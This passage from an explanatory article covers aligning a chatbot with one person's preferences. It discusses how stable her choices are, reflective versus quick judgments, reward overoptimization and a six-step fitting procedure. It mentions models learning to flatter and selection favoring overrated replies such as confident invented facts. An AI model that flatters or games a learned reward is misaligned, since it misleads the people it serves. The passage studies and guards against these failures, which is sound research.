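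A model's stability is also limited by its training data. Goldberg had hundreds of ratings from each psychologist. A model fitted to 15 comparisons will give the same answer every day, but a different 15 comparisons from the same person might have produced a noticeably different model.

### First reactions, reflection and stated principles

A developer could train a model on A's usual choices, on the choices she would make after checking the facts or thinking longer, or on the principles she describes. These may all differ. A quick choice records her first reaction, so a model trained on quick choices could learn that she enjoys flattery, even if she would rather have honest criticism.

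A person's answers also depend on how the question is asked. Ghafouri and colleagues describe experiments in which people choose one option but give the rejected option a higher score. They also cite the finding that people choose differently when the same medical outcome is described as a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate. They list four signs of a genuine preference, of which repeated labels test only the first: it lasts over time, survives a change of wording, predicts what the person does, and fits with her related attitudes.

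Stated principles are easy for A to read and correct, but hard to apply. PRISM participants wrote their own instructions for a chatbot. In Shenfeld and colleagues' simulated comparison, replies based on these instructions beat ordinary replies 61.9% of the time, while replies based on rewards learned from five choices did so 76.7% of the time. A language model made those choices and judged the results, so actual participants might have ranked the two methods differently.

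*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports how often people preferred a chatbot's personalized replies to replies written without memories of the person. When the chatbot was instructed to use memories only if they would clearly improve the answer, people preferred the personalized reply in 43.3% of cases and the one without memories in 40.6%. When it was encouraged to personalize whenever possible, they preferred the personalized reply in 34.6% of cases and the one without memories in 49.3%. Someone who once asked for explanations suited to her profession may not want every later answer to mention her job.

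The best target depends on what the chatbot is for. A's first reactions are a reasonable guide to humor and tone. Advice about health or money should follow what she endorses after reflection, so she needs time to check the replies before comparing them. Her stated principles can set limits in both cases, and when they conflict with her choices, the developer should ask her which to follow.

### How selection finds the predictor's errors

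A predictor that is right on average can still be wrong about the replies it selects. A would probably like the reply with the highest predicted approval, but the model probably also overrates it. Suppose A's true approval of replies has a standard deviation of 1 and the model's errors are independent with the same standard deviation. The table shows the average result of choosing the top-scoring reply. The last column assumes that one reply in 100 also has a feature that the model overrates by 6 points, such as a confident but invented fact.

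| Replies to choose from | Predicted approval | Actual approval | Chance that a badly overrated reply is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 4% |
| 40 | 3.06 | 1.53 | 33% |
| 400 | 4.20 | 2.10 | 98% |

Choosing from more replies still helps A when the model's errors are ordinary, although she gets only half the improvement the model predicts. If the model makes rare large errors, adding more replies eventually hurts her, because an overrated reply will nearly always be chosen once it is available. A test on randomly chosen replies could easily miss these errors, since they affect only 1% of replies.

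*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) demonstrated this decline using one reward model in place of human judges and another trained to imitate it. As replies were optimized harder against the imitation, the original model's scores first rose and then fell. Imitations trained on less data gave worse results, which suggests that rewards based on a handful of comparisons are at risk. The risk is probably greatest for people with unusual standards, whose judgments current models predict less well.

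Barreto and colleagues found that replies picked using the personal reward beat those picked using the shared reward more often as the number of replies to choose from grew, up to 40. However, their simulated users had simple, perfectly consistent tastes, and 40 replies may be too few to reveal rare errors.

More recently, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that language model judges and existing reward models with access to people's memories chose the personalized reply substantially more often than the people did. A developer who used them to select replies would therefore give people more personalization than they want. If the developer then evaluated the replies with a similar judge, the result would look like a success. Bose and colleagues point out that most evaluations of personalized replies have this weakness, because the people in an old dataset aren't available to judge new replies.

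Developers can reduce the effect of extreme reward errors by capping the scores. Poddar and colleagues replace a raw reward with the average probability that the person would prefer the output to others in the data. This probability can't exceed 1, so a single extreme error counts for less, and rewards for different people are on the same scale. The method doesn't correct the error, so an overrated output can still rank first.

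### A procedure for one person

A developer who wants to align a chatbot with A's judgments could proceed as follows.

1. Decide whether to copy her first reactions or her considered judgments, and word the questions accordingly. Include a "no preference" option and randomize which reply comes first.
2. Ask for about 30 comparisons on requests she would really make. At least two weeks later, repeat 15 of them without notice and add 30 new ones for testing. Fifteen repeats measure her consistency only to within about 11 points, so combine them with other people's repeats to find out which kinds of comparison are unstable.
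3. Fit her weights on the first session and test them on the new comparisons from the second. Compare the result with a shared reward, with the average person's weights and with a stranger's weights. If hers don't do better across a group of users, use the shared reward.
4. Abstain where her preferences are unstable. If she answers half of all comparisons firmly and the other half at random, leaving out the second half raises the highest possible accuracy from 75% to 100%. For those requests, give the ordinary reply or ask her what she wants. If she is consistent but the model is unsure, collect more comparisons instead.
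5. Check the replies that the system actually selects. From time to time, show her a selected reply and an ordinary one without saying which is which. Fifty such checks have a standard error of about 7 points, enough to tell a win rate of 67% from 50%. Start by choosing among a few replies, and increase the number only while she keeps preferring the results.
6. When her win rate drops, repeat some old comparisons before changing the model. If her answers now vary at random, abstain more often. If they consistently favor a different kind of reply, refit her weights using recent answers. Keep the old weights so that she can return to them, and let her start again from the shared reward whenever she likes.
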